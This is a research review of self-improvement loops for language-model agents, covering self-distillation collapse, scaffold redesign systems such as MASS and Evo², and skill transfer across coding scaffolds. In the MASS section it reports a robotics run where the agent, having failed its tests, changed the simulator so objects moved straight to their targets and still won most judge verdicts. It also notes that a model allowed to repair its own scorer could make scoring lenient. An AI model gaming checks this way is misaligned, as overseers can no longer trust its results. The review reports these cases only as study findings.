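Jin and colleagues tested agents on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as finding an object, cleaning it and putting it away. In each cycle, the model attempted 960 tasks and wrote a summary of what went right or wrong in each attempt. The student then learned from a teacher that had the summary in its prompt. Each cycle started from the previous cycle's final weights and used new runs.

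The experiment included OEL and an adapted version of SDPO, which both distil privileged context. It also included plain rejection sampling fine-tuning on successful runs. This table shows the success rate of Qwen3-8B on 128 unfamiliar tasks without summaries. The untrained model scored 57.0%.

| Method | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling fine-tuning | 60.4 | 61.2 | 63.8 |
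| SDPO | 66.1 | 64.1 | 49.2 |
| OEL | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO with ReSAIL | 72.1 | 73.2 | 75.3 |
| OEL with ReSAIL | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

After one cycle, OEL was 6 points ahead of rejection sampling fine-tuning, but after three it was 22 points behind and well below the untrained model. A developer who compared the methods after one cycle would have picked the wrong one. On familiar tasks, OEL fell from a peak of 73.4% to 58.3%, still above the untrained model's 49.5%. Across two model sizes and three test sets, OEL finished below its first-cycle score in all six cases, and SDPO finished below its own in five.

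The slow rise in scores with rejection sampling fine-tuning is less certain than the collapse. The method's final score had a standard deviation of 5.3 points across repeated evaluations, and its score on TextCraft, a crafting game, fell from 66.0% to 58.7% over three cycles.

### When the student becomes a bad teacher

Jin and colleagues suggest that repeating the cycle makes the model a worse teacher. Training gets the student to act without summaries but does nothing to preserve its ability to use them. In the next cycle, the same model becomes the teacher and has to use a summary in its prompt.

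To test this, they gave Qwen3-4B the same set of summaries after every cycle, all written by the original model. The runs below used OEL with two changes to how it weights training steps, and with or without an extra term that preserves the use of summaries:

| Model | Alone | With summaries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.6 | 49.2 | +9.6 |
| Cycle 1, no retention | 60.4 | 61.5 | +1.1 |
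| Cycle 2, no retention | 58.9 | 52.6 | −6.3 |
| Cycle 3, no retention | 45.6 | 44.8 | −0.8 |
| Cycle 1, with retention | 57.3 | 58.9 | +1.6 |
| Cycle 2, with retention | 63.5 | 69.8 | +6.3 |
| Cycle 3, with retention | 67.2 | 70.3 | +3.1 |

Without retention, the summaries barely helped the model after one cycle and made it worse after two. Some loss of benefit is natural, because a better model has less to learn from the original model's summaries. But the model trained with retention was at least as good by the second cycle, and the same summaries still helped it.

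Chen and colleagues provide more direct evidence from agents that research questions on the web. Their agents collected lessons from earlier runs. The teacher saw either the whole list throughout a run or, at each step, only the lessons that a selector judged relevant. In the experiments below, the teacher completed whole runs with its lessons, and Qwen3-4B learned from the successful ones. The scores are for WebWalkerQA, a web-browsing test on which the untrained model scored 16.6%:

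| Lessons | Student after cycle 2 | Same model with lessons | Student after cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, whole list | 31.0 | 14.1 | 12.8 |
| Written by Qwen, whole list | 18.7 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| Written by DeepSeek-V4, chosen at each step | 30.7 | 34.6 | 33.1 |
| Written by Qwen, chosen at each step | 28.5 | 31.3 | 30.0 |

The middle column gives the third-cycle teacher's score, and in every row the next student scored within two points of it. In the top row, a model that scored 31.0% alone dropped to 14.1% when it was given its own lessons, and a student trained on those runs scored 12.8%. The trainers had already discarded the failed runs, so filtering for success didn't prevent the collapse.

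One symptom was that models stopped searching. After three cycles with the whole list of lessons, the model answered without using any tools in 64% of cases, but it never did so when lessons were chosen at each step. A teacher that has not yet begun to search but already sees advice about finishing may favour answering too early, much like a teacher that has seen the answer.

### Preserving the ability to teach

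ReSAIL adds three things to OEL or SDPO. The first is selection: the trainer measures how much the summary changes the teacher's token probabilities at each step, and distils only the steps with the largest changes (the top 5% on ALFWorld). The second is balancing, which gives every run with selected steps the same total weight. The third is retention, which penalises the student for changing how it acts when it does have the summary:

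total loss = distillation loss + λ × average KL(π_student(· | h, c), π_teacher(· | h, c))

Here h is the history of the run, c is the summary, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the penalty term, both models take the summary as input. The teacher is a frozen copy of the model from the start of the cycle.

Jin and colleagues tested the parts separately on Qwen3-4B, which started at 39.6% on unfamiliar tasks:

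| Version of OEL | Cycle 1 | Cycle 2 | Cycle 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Selection | 61.5 | 56.5 | 37.8 |
| Balancing | 51.3 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Retention | 49.0 | 49.7 | 53.9 |
| Selection and balancing | 60.4 | 58.9 | 45.6 |
| All three | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |

Selection helps the model learn more in each cycle but doesn't prevent the collapse. Selection alone gave the best score after one cycle and the worst after three. Retention has little effect in the first cycle but keeps later cycles from undoing what the model learned in it. In the first cycle, the full method used about 23% more computation than plain OEL.

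Jin and colleagues also tried replacing retention with a penalty on changes to how the model acts *without* a summary. This version reached 65.9% after three cycles, compared with 67.2% for the original, a difference well within the noise. Much of the benefit may therefore come from limiting how much each cycle changes the model, whatever is in its prompt. However, the original penalty produced a better teacher, which scored 70.3% with summaries, compared with 62.2% for the replacement. If the proposed cause is right, that advantage should show up in later cycles, which the experiment didn't run.

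ReSAIL stops the collapse but does not produce compounding gains. With OEL, the 4B model gained 17.7, 6.2 and 3.7 points in successive cycles, and the 8B model gained 13.8, 2.6 and 5.0.

### Changing what the teacher sees and does

Chen and colleagues recommend a different remedy with three parts:

- Write lessons as general principles. Lessons about particular runs helped for one cycle and then pushed the model below its starting point. In a sample of these, 94% contained details specific to one question and 74% contained a particular web address or domain.
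- Choose lessons for each step instead of showing the whole list.
- Let the teacher complete the run, and train the student on the successful results.

The first part agrees with *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of self-distillation, which argues that the harm comes from the kind of privileged information and not from self-distillation itself.

The third part is more surprising, because on-policy training usually helps to prevent drift. After one cycle, it scored 35.0% on WebWalkerQA, compared with 30.6% for training on the teacher's runs. By the third cycle, it had fallen to 31.5%, while training on the teacher's runs had risen to 33.1%. The gap after three cycles was wider on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where on-policy training scored 25.6% and training on the teacher's runs scored 33.3%. Chen and colleagues explain that a teacher commenting on a student's poor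 run can only correct individual steps and can't show what a good run looks like. The student's runs also grew long, averaging 21.9 turns after one on-policy update, compared with 4.5 for the teacher.

Training on the teacher's runs is not enough to prevent collapse, since the whole-list versions also trained on them and collapsed. Using the teacher's runs also requires new runs in the environment during training, whereas OEL and ReSAIL can train on stored runs.

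Most of these experiments also used a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4, to write and select the lessons. The paper is inconsistent about whether DeepSeek-V4 produced the teacher's runs as well. When Qwen3-4B wrote and selected its own lessons, its score rose from 16.6% to 29.0% in the first cycle. It then remained stable, at 28.5% and 30.0% in the next two cycles, so nearly all of the gain came from the first.

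Self-distillation can also collapse within a single cycle. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that a Qwen3-4B agent's success rate on validation tasks fell from 13.3% after five training steps to zero after fifteen. Its outputs became much more random, which the paper attributes to training towards targets that the student couldn't reach without the privileged information. Training the model on how it acted when it had that information could improve its performance both with and without it.

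### Loops that kept improving

OEL did keep improving from cycle to cycle on Frozen Lake and Sokoban, where Dong and colleagues first tested it. On Frozen Lake, the model's responses also shrank to about 70% of their original length by the third round. These games lasted at most five turns, compared with 30 steps in ALFWorld, and their hidden rules were the same on every map, so a lesson from one game applied to the next. In the ALFWorld version, each summary came from the same run it helped to teach, and it could contain details that the student had no way to know. These differences may explain why OEL succeeded on the games and failed on ALFWorld, but nobody has tested this directly.

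A phone agent improved more. *UI-Voyager* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on successful runs in AndroidWorld, a set of 116 phone tasks. A program judged each run by checking the state of the phone. Each round used new tasks, made by changing details such as times, quantities and file names in the originals. The share of tasks solved in one attempt rose from 37% to 73% in three rounds.

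But the first round brought the model to 64%, and its training runs came from Qwen3-VL models of various sizes. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from a round that included ordinary distillation from larger models. Lin and colleagues report no version trained only on the small model's runs, so how much the larger models contributed is unknown. The next two rounds used the agent's own runs and added about 9 points, which is better evidence for a self-improvement loop. Pass@k also rose, so the agent wasn't just becoming more consistent on tasks it could already do. Still, the new training tasks were variations on the test's templates, so the result shows that the agent got better at this set of tasks, not at using phones in general.

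After the third round, the researchers changed the training method. They looked for moments when a successful run and a failed run reached the same screen but the agent acted differently, then trained the model to take the successful run's action in the failed run's situation. This raised the score to 81%, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning from the same starting point levelled off at about 76%.

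### Restarting after a plateau

In the longest of these loops, Xin, Zheng and colleagues trained BFS-Prover-V2, a model that proves theorems in Lean (*Scaling up Multi-Turn Off-Policy RL and Multi-Agent Tree Search*, 2025). In each round, they ran about 10 million tree searches on problems from a collection of 3 million and trained the model on the steps of successful proofs. They left out steps to which the model already gave a very high probability, which teach it little, and the least likely steps, which tended to be needlessly complicated.

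Progress still stalled after a number of rounds, which Xin and colleagues attribute to the model settling into a narrow style of proof. When that happened, they restarted it:

1. The current prover solved all of the earlier problems again, often finding shorter proofs.
2. A stricter version of the filter discarded most of the steps.
3. A fresh copy of a general pre-trained model learned from what remained, then returned to the loop.

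The score fell at first, then recovered and passed its previous peak. Xin and colleagues report that this kept the prover improving over dozens of rounds. The version with 7 billion weights reached 82.4% on miniF2F, compared with 73.0% for the earlier BFS-Prover it started from. The version with 32 billion weights reached 86.1%, or 95.1% when Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the theorems into smaller goals.

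All of these scores include extensive search, so they show that the whole system improved, but not how much the model could prove alone. The experiments also had no control for the restarts. A prover that continued for the same number of rounds without them might have stayed on its plateau or recovered more slowly.

### Comparing the runs

This table compares the main experiments. "Previous" means that each cycle trained the model from the cycle before, whereas STaR and ReST-EM started again from the original model each time.

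| Loop | Verifier | Fresh tasks | Starting weights | Cycles | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OEL, ALFWorld, 8B | No filter, but summaries reflect success or failure | New runs, tasks can recur | Previous | 3 | 57.0 → 66.7 → 61.7 → 41.4 |
| SDPO, ALFWorld, 8B | Same | Same | Previous | 3 | 57.0 → 66.1 → 64.1 → 49.2 |
| OEL with ReSAIL, ALFWorld, 8B | Same | Same | Previous | 3 | 57.0 → 70.8 → 73.4 → 78.4 |
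| Rejection sampling, ALFWorld, 8B | Success in the simulation | Same | Previous | 3 | 57.0 → 60.4 → 61.2 → 63.8 |
| Web agent, own lessons, whole list | Successful runs only | New runs, fixed set of 15,000 questions | Previous | 3 | 16.6 → 21.0 → 18.7 → 8.5 |
| Web agent, own lessons, chosen at each step | Same | Same | Previous | 3 | 16.6 → 29.0 → 28.5 → 30.0 |
| UI-Voyager | Program that checks the phone | New variations every round | Previous | 3 | 37 → 64 → 73 (after rounds 1 and 3) |
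| BFS-Prover-V2, 7B | Lean | Collection of 3 million problems | Previous, with restarts from a base model | Dozens | 73.0 → 82.4, with search |

UI-Voyager and BFS-Prover-V2 combined strict checks with a large supply of problems, which fits the theory. But they differ from the other loops in almost every other way, so we can't tell from the table which feature mattered. A strict check wasn't enough for rejection sampling on ALFWorld, which gained only a few points. OEL with ReSAIL gained far more without filtering out any failures.

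### What three cycles can show

A success rate can also rise while the model loses abilities that the test doesn't measure. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, repeatedly fine-tuned a voice agent on runs that passed automatic checks for correctness, brevity and other requirements. No check covered how early the agent began looking things up while the user was still speaking, and that timing drifted from round to round. The brevity check also weakened the agent's ability to chain several searches. In a later stage of reinforcement learning, a reward that omitted timing cut early lookups from 100% to 21% of the relevant cases, while correctness stayed the same. Adding timing to the reward raised them to 61%.

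Three cycles are enough to show that a method can fail, since OEL's 25-point fall on ALFWorld is far too large to be noise from 128 test tasks. But a method that improves for three cycles may not keep improving, because a loop whose verifier misses some kinds of error can peak in the third. The final 5-point gain for OEL with ReSAIL amounts to about six tasks, and the reported error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained model. A second training run might have given a different curve.

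Apart from the 32-billion-weight prover, the students in these experiments had at most 8 billion weights. Larger models may be better at using lessons and so remain effective teachers over more cycles, but the ALFWorld results show no such trend. Between the first and third cycles, OEL's score on unfamiliar tasks fell by 9 points with the 4B model and 25 points with the 8B model.

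## Does the trained model build better scaffolds for the next round?

In most of the loops above, people designed the scaffold once and every cycle reused it. After training, a fixed scaffold can stop adding any gain, as happened in Zhao and colleagues' experiment on legal charges. If a person has to design a new scaffold each time, the loop can go only as fast as people design them. A model that designs better scaffolds than its predecessor could restore the gain without human help, so this ability is the test of whether the process is recursive.

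To find out whether the trained model designs better scaffolds, an experimenter has to let it design the scaffold and have the old model do the work. A higher scaffolded score after training isn't enough evidence, because the trained model may just work better inside any scaffold.

### Why a fixed scaffold goes stale

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoScaffold*, studied scaffolds that consist only of extra text in the student's prompt during reinforcement learning, such as a strategy for one type of task. GRPO needs both successes and failures in a group of attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of G attempts contains both is

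1 − (1 − p)^G − p^G

With eight attempts at a task, the chance of seeing both successes and failures is 15% when the success rate is 2%, 99% when it is 50%, and 15% again when it is 98%. A hint that raises the success rate from 2% to 50% therefore makes a task far more useful for training. Once the student succeeds half the time without the hint, the same hint might raise its success rate to 98% and remove most of the training signal.

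In AutoScaffold, GPT-5.5 acts as the teacher. Every 10 training steps, it reads statistics and selected runs, then rewrites the text for each type of task. It tests new text on reserved tasks before adopting it. On ALFWorld, the student often placed one object when the task called for two, so the teacher added a strategy for finding the second. Later it replaced broad procedures with short reminders. This table shows the success rate of a student with 1.5 billion weights, always tested without a scaffold:

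| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full AutoScaffold | 93.9% |
| Updates every 20 steps | 90.4% |
| Reinforcement learning without scaffolds | 86.7% |
| Scaffold text on every task | 86.0% |
| New text adopted without testing | 79.8% |
| Fixed set of skills from an earlier project | 78.6% |

Scaffolding every task hurts because the student never practises without help. The full method gives the text to at most half of the groups. The fixed skills did worst, but they weren't written for this student, so the comparison exaggerates how much updating helps. A fairer test continued training from several points for 20 steps with the revised text, the previous text or no text. The revised text gave the best result every time.

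A stronger model doesn't necessarily make a scaffold stale, though. *Co-Evolving Harnesses and Models* (2026) reports that a scaffold tuned for a Qwen model raised that model's success rate from 29.2% to 78.0%. The same scaffold raised the success rate of the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84.4% to 93.6%. It removed 69% of Qwen's failures and 59% of Gemini's. Gemini had not trained on runs from this scaffold, so the scaffold still had plenty to add.

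AutoScaffold shows that renewing a scaffold is worthwhile, but its teacher is far stronger than its student, so it doesn't show that a student can renew a scaffold itself.

### One model in three roles

*Recursive Self-Improvement Through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents MASS, a method that uses a single model, Qwen3.6-27B, to solve tasks, judge the results and redesign part of its own scaffold. That part is the workflow, a text that divides a task between an orchestrator and several subagents, all copies of the model. It specifies each subagent's role and instructions, what the subagent must report back, and the order of the calls. The surrounding program and its tools stay fixed.

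1. The model carries out a research task, such as testing a trading strategy, under the current workflow.
2. It compares the resulting code and report with the best so far and explains its verdict.
3. It uses this feedback to write a new workflow, and the search repeats.
4. It runs the best workflow for each task 18 times and ranks the results by comparing them in pairs.
5. The trainer takes the top runs, removes the workflow from the orchestrator's prompt, and fine-tunes the model on them.

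GPT-5.5 wrote the tasks, which cover finance, pharmacy and robotics. Nine were for training, but for one of those the search found no workflow better than the one it started with. The other eight supplied 119 runs for the first cycle. The loop uses no answer key or outside judge. The training examples show the model solving tasks, never judging results or designing workflows, so any improvement in those two roles is a side effect.

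### What improved over two cycles

Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 compare the models' work on three test tasks, with no workflow in the prompt. The first-generation student won 53.9% of verdicts against the original model. The second-generation student won 69.9% against the original model and 60.8% against the first-generation student.

Taken at face value, the gains compounded, since the second cycle improved the model more than the first. But the first figure comes from only 30 pairs of runs, each with six verdicts, so its standard error could be as high as 9 points. The first student won fewer than half of the verdicts on two of the three tasks. The three win rates also fit together poorly. If they combined like Elo ratings, the two steps would give about 64% over the original, not 69.9%. (On public benchmarks, the gains were uneven.)

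The model's agreement with the outside judges rose from 0.73 to 0.91 and then 0.93. This is encouraging for a loop that judges its own work, but the outside judges are also language models and can reward the wrong thing. In one robotics run, the student failed two of its tests and then had the simulator changed so that objects moved directly towards their targets. Five of the six verdicts still favoured that run.

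Much of the first cycle's gain probably came from the student using subagents more often without being told to. Without that instruction, the original model used them in 1 of 110 runs, compared with 48 for the first student and 87 for the second. But the original could already use subagents, and it formed a team every time it was told to. When both the original and the first student were told to form a team, the student's win rate over 11 tasks was 53.5%, compared with 62.4% without the instruction.

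The first student also had much of the workflows' gain left to learn. Without a workflow, it won only 17.3% of verdicts against the best runs made with one. The second cycle could therefore have improved the model by distilling more of that gain, even if the new workflows were no better than the old ones.

### Were the new workflows better?

To answer this, Lee and colleagues gave the first student's workflows to the original model. The table shows average win rates over 12 tasks and 11 rounds of search:

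| System | Opponent | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Student with its own workflows | Original with its own workflows | 80% |
| Original with the student's workflows | Original with its own workflows | 64% |
| Original with the student's workflows | Original with no workflow | 63% |
| Original with the student's workflows | Student with the same workflows | 29% |

The 64% win rate, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, is the key result because the same model did the work on both sides. When both models used the student's workflows, the student won 71% of the time, or about 2.4 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives a little over 4 to 1, close to the 4 to 1 in the first row. By this rough calculation, better workflows account for about two fifths of the improvement and better execution for the rest.

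This is evidence that training on solved tasks also made the model better at designing workflows. The improvement may not generalize, because the 12 tasks include the eight that supplied the training runs, and the student may have learned what works on those eight in particular. The student also carried out and judged the work during its own search, so the 64% measures the whole search and not just skill at writing workflows.

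The control also covers only one cycle. To show that the loop renews itself, the second student's workflows would have to beat the first student's when the same model executes both. Lee and colleagues don't report that comparison. They also don't report a second cycle that reused the first cycle's workflows, which would show how much the new workflows added.

### What slows the search

Another experiment kept the original model as the executor and used GPT-5.5 either as the judge alone or as both the judge and the optimiser, which rewrites the workflow. Replacing both helped more than replacing only the judge. Lee and colleagues conclude that the optimiser limits the search more than the judge does. They infer this from the difference between the two versions, since they never replaced the optimiser alone. The inference is plausible because the original judge already agreed with the outside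 judges 73% of the time.

The model is limited more by how quickly it finds good workflows than by what it can eventually find. With the original model in every role, 20 rounds of search produced a workflow that won all six verdicts against the unaided model on 11 of the 12 tasks. But good workflows were often followed by bad ones, and some of this was luck. In one case, two runs used identical workflows and the same random seed, but one won every verdict while the other got stuck repeating a command and lost them all. A search that tries each workflow only once can easily keep one that won by luck.

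Lee and colleagues also compared team runs with single-agent runs as training data. The student trained on the 119 team runs won 68.3% of verdicts against the original on five tasks. A student trained on 290 single-agent runs won 64.0%, although it processed 42 million training tokens, compared with 29 million for the team-trained student. The comparison isn't well matched, because the team runs came from eight tasks and the single-agent runs from four. Team runs also took about 2.4 times as many tokens to generate as single-agent runs. Four of the five tasks had supplied training data for both students. On the fifth, the team-trained student won 48.3%, the same as a student trained on 78 single-agent runs.

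MASS also automates only part of the loop. The model rewrites its workflow, but people chose the training recipe and the data selection method, and neither changes as the model improves.

### Training the designer directly

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evo²*, made scaffold design the thing to train. They used two copies of Qwen3.8-27B. One stays fixed and does the tasks, while the other learns to edit the scaffold's code and to diagnose what its edits did. The reward for an edit is

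reward = score with the new scaffold − score with the old scaffold

The executor never changes, so a higher score must come from the scaffold or from chance. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises, the untrained designer's best scaffold scored 61.8% and the trained designer's scored 78.0%. On LoCoMo, which tests memory of long conversations, the score rose from 47.2 to 56.5. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 46.0% to 51.0%, a gain small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.086).

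Evo² provides stronger evidence of better design than MASS does, because its coding scores come from running tests rather than from a model's opinion. But unlike MASS, Evo² has no distillation step, so its executor never learns from the better scaffolds. Neither experiment shows a model repeatedly absorbing a scaffold it designed and then designing a better one.

### Other systems that change both

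SIA, one of the first systems to update both scaffold and weights, uses one model to design the scaffold and trains another. According to Lee and colleagues, a Claude Sonnet agent edits the scaffold and starts training runs for a smaller open model. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports that SIA reached 70.1% on LawBench, a test of legal tasks, compared with 50.0% from changing the scaffold alone. Training the weights clearly helped, but it doesn't improve Claude, so the next round of scaffold edits doesn't come from a better designer.

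*HarnessX* (2026) uses the same runs to revise the scaffold and to train the model by reinforcement learning. The paper argues that scaffold edits alone eventually reach the limits of the model, while training alone runs out of useful signal. Doing both scored 4.7% higher than revising the scaffold alone. That figure combines any improvement in scaffold design with better execution, two effects that the MASS control was built to separate.

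*Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains one model to both solve tasks and edit its own scaffold, without an outside designer. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* reports that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 86.98% on text classification, compared with 86.8% for a 120-billion-parameter model paired with Claude Code. The smaller model is also allowed to repair the program that scores its work, but only where those scores disagree with a trusted outside measure. Without this restriction, it could raise its score by making the scoring more lenient.

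*Co-Harness* (2026) suggests that such loops should bring new gains because a stronger model gets far enough to run into scaffold problems that a weaker one never reached. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) warns that as the model and scaffold both change, the scaffold may start to require behaviour the model hasn't learned, or prevent it from using abilities it already has. It proposes letting each round draw on earlier scaffolds and earlier versions of the model, instead of always continuing from the latest pair.

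## Do skills learned from one scaffold carry over to other tasks and tools?

A loop that revises its own scaffold keeps changing the prompts and tools that the model has learned to use. If the skills learned in one cycle depend on that cycle's scaffold, the next redesign loses part of the gain.

A model might learn to fix bugs in Python projects inside OpenHands, an open-source scaffold for coding agents. Its skills could then carry over to new tasks in the same scaffold (such as writing documentation), to the same bugs in a different scaffold (such as Anthropic's Claude Code), or to another domain (such as customer service).

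Planning, splitting a job into parts and checking the result should help in any scaffold, but other habits suit only one scaffold. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) lists three: the format of commands, the order in which the scaffold presents the history, and its cues for when to reflect or stop. A successful run contains both kinds of habit, and ordinary fine-tuning teaches both. The format alone can decide the outcome, because an agent that can't write valid tool calls fails whatever else it can do (*SERA*, 2026).

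*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a case in which nothing carried over. A model was trained on its own runs in a specialised scaffold for planning chemical syntheses, then returned to a plainer one. Its score stayed at 12% after training because it used up its turns calling tools that the plainer scaffold didn't have.

### The same bugs in another scaffold

A fair test needs the untrained model's score in every scaffold, since even small changes to a scaffold can greatly affect that score. In *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* (2026), a mild change to the tool definitions raised an untrained model's success rate on household tasks from 3.3% to 16.5%.

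This table shows the baselines from *DCAS* (Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan, 2026) for four trained coding models, given as the percentage of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with the change from the untrained model in brackets. SWE-Lego and Nebius learned from OpenHands runs, and the other two learned from other sources.

| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-swe-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
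| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego | 52.6 (+23.6) | 44.2 (+21.0) | 8.4 (−10.0) | 37.6 (+29.6) |
| SERA | 54.2 (+25.2) | 33.4 (+10.2) | 35.8 (+17.4) | 26.4 (+18.4) |
| Nex-N1 | 50.5 (+21.5) | 50.8 (+27.6) | 26.2 (+7.8) | 15.6 (+7.6) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, untrained | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius | 49.7 (+24.5) | 46.0 (+19.2) | 35.8 (+8.2) | 20.4 (+6.4) |

Thangarajah and colleagues find that trained models' scores vary more between scaffolds, in percentage points, than untrained models' scores do, and conclude that training ties a model to its scaffold. But a trained model can lose a smaller share of its score. Untrained Qwen3-32B loses 72% of its score when it moves from OpenHands to mini-swe-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines that offers only a command line, while the trained SWE-Lego loses 29%. Training also raised the score in 11 of 12 cases outside OpenHands.

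The share of the gain that carried over varied widely. In Claude Code, SWE-Lego kept 89% of its OpenHands gain and Nebius kept 78%. In mini-swe-agent, SWE-Lego gained more than it had in OpenHands, while Nebius kept 26%. These shares are rough because the trained models' OpenHands scores come from earlier reports and the other scores come from new runs.

SWE-Lego did worse in OpenCode than its untrained version because the scaffold couldn't parse its tool calls, so most of its runs contained no usable action. Since these were syntax failures, we can't tell from them whether the model could still find and fix the bugs.

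### Is planning the skill that transfers?

Thangarajah and colleagues think that differences in planning explain much of the gap between scaffolds. They collected 576 successful runs by GLM-4.7 in Claude Code, in which the model first wrote a plan and then carried it out, and trained Qwen3-Coder-30B on them. This table shows its scores before and after training:

| Scaffold | Without a plan | With its own plan |
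|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 42.8 → 52.8 | 48.2 → 55.8 |
| OpenCode | 46.0 → 47.6 | 47.4 → 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 → 39.2 | 37.2 → 42.4 |

The paper reports gains of 3.4 points in OpenCode and 7.0 in mini-swe-agent, but in these comparisons the trained model used a plan and the untrained model did not. When both models plan, the gains are 2.0 and 5.2 points, compared with 7.6 in Claude Code. With 500 tasks, the difference between two independent scores has a standard error of about 3 points, so the OpenCode gain could be due to chance.

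A student trained only on the planning phase scored 53.8% in Claude Code without writing a plan. Thangarajah and colleagues conclude that it had absorbed the scaffold's way of organising work. However, the planning phase supplied about 25 training examples per task, one for each turn, and the model could explore the code with Claude Code's tools in these turns, so the student may have learned to use the tools. The same may be true of the student trained on both phases, which would help explain why it gained less in the other two scaffolds.

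### Training in many scaffolds at once

One remedy is to vary the scaffold during training. Bai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, divided a scaffold into five components: the system prompt, tools, tool output, memory management and workflow. They wrote three versions of each, which gives 3⁵ = 243 possible scaffolds, and trained on 18 of them. Across these 18, each version of one component appears with each version of every other component exactly twice, so the model can't learn to rely on a particular pairing.

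They compared this with reinforcement learning in one fixed scaffold for the same number of steps. These are the scores of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model on ClawGym-Bench, a set of office-style computer tasks:

| Training | Original scaffold | 18 unseen combinations | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 34.8 | 37.6 |
| One scaffold | 59.8 | 48.1 | 46.0 |
| 18 scaffolds | 59.6 | 58.6 | 49.6 |

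Training with varied scaffold components barely lowered performance in the original scaffold and added 10.5 points in unseen combinations of components. But training had already included the component versions in those combinations separately. Claude Code is a harder test, and the advantage there was 3.6 points.

When Bai and colleagues changed both the benchmark and the scaffold, training in one scaffold carried over poorly, but training in 18 improved scores on both benchmarks they used. On PinchBench, another set of office and coding tasks, the model scored 51.5 in Claude Code before training, 50.3 after training in one scaffold and 59.8 after training in 18. On JobBench-Easy, a test of professional work, the scores were 7.0, 10.1 and 14.2.

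Training on more scaffolds helped only up to a point. With a 4-billion-weight model, going from one scaffold to three raised the score on unseen combinations by 11.4 points, and going to 18 added another 4.0. Training on all 243 with the same budget did worse than training on 18, even though the 243 included every test combination. Nex-N1 had also learned from runs in many formats, yet it gained less than 8 points in two of the four scaffolds. The kind of variation therefore seems to matter as well as the amount. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) attributes the model's steady performance across scaffolds to varied tools and formats in the training data, though this is the developer's own assessment.

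### From a fixed workflow to a free agent

A larger change is to move from a scaffold that makes most of the decisions to one that leaves them to the model. In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) started with a fixed repair workflow called Agentless. Code outside the model sets the order of the steps, and the model finds the relevant file, writes a patch, or writes a test that reproduces the bug, each in a single response.

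A 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model was trained for this workflow in three stages, first on about 150 billion tokens of software data, then on reasoning generated by DeepSeek R1, and finally with reinforcement learning. With one patch and one test per task, it solved 48.0% of SWE-bench Verified. When it generated 40 patches and 40 tests per task and chose the patch that did best on those tests, it solved 60.4%.

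The researchers then fine-tuned Kimi-Dev on 5,016 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet in SWE-agent, a scaffold in which the model chooses every action. Kimi-Dev solved 48.6% of tasks in one attempt. SWE-agent-LM, trained on the same runs, had scored 40.2%, but it has only 32 billion weights, so the better baseline is the original 72-billion-weight model with the same fine-tuning. Kimi-Dev matched that model's best score after training on only 100 of the runs.

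This is strong evidence that the earlier training made the new scaffold easier to learn, but the fixed workflow may not explain all of the benefit. After both were trained on 200 SWE-agent runs, a model that had completed only the first stage performed about as well as Kimi-Dev. More than half of the tokens in that stage came from synthetic data that included reasoning and examples of agents at work.

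To find out which skills had carried over, the researchers examined three attempts at each of the 500 tasks. The agent's first complete patch, before testing, was correct in 605 of Kimi-Dev's attempts, compared with 484 for the original model after the same fine-tuning. Testing and revising then added 113 successes for Kimi-Dev and 94 for the original model. So 121 of Kimi-Dev's 140 extra successes came from better first patches, and only 19 came from later work. This suggests that Kimi-Dev mostly carried over skill at finding and fixing bugs, with a smaller contribution from checking.

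### New tasks and other domains

Skills carry over between coding tasks more easily when the tasks involve similar actions. *Hybrid-Gym* (2026) reports that training an agent to locate functions in a large project also helped it fix bugs, but far less when the experimenters removed the file-editing steps from its training runs. Writing documentation inside a large project prepared the agent for bug repair better than writing short standalone programs did. Training on harder tasks and longer runs also transferred better. The tests used a small, easy subset of SWE-bench, so the exact ranking is uncertain.

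MASS is a cleaner test of transfer between domains, because the scaffold stayed the same. Lee and colleagues trained their model on its own team runs in finance, robotics and pharmacy, then tested it on six public benchmarks without any workflow in the prompt. The figures after the ± are standard deviations over repeated trials:

| Benchmark | Original | After cycle 1 | After cycle 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
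| MLR-Bench (machine-learning papers, out of 10) | 1.58 ± 0.38 | 1.80 ± 0.30 | 2.40 ± 0.28 |
| ScienceAgentBench (scientific programs, %) | 28.8 ± 1.5 | 30.4 ± 2.0 | 31.7 ± 2.0 |
| AstaBench (research projects, from 0 to 1) | 0.053 ± 0.002 | 0.055 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.017 |
| DSBench (data modelling, normalised score) | 0.473 ± 0.029 | 0.465 ± 0.011 | 0.482 ± 0.025 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks, %) | 37.5 ± 2.2 | 35.3 ± 2.1 | 35.2 ± 1.7 |
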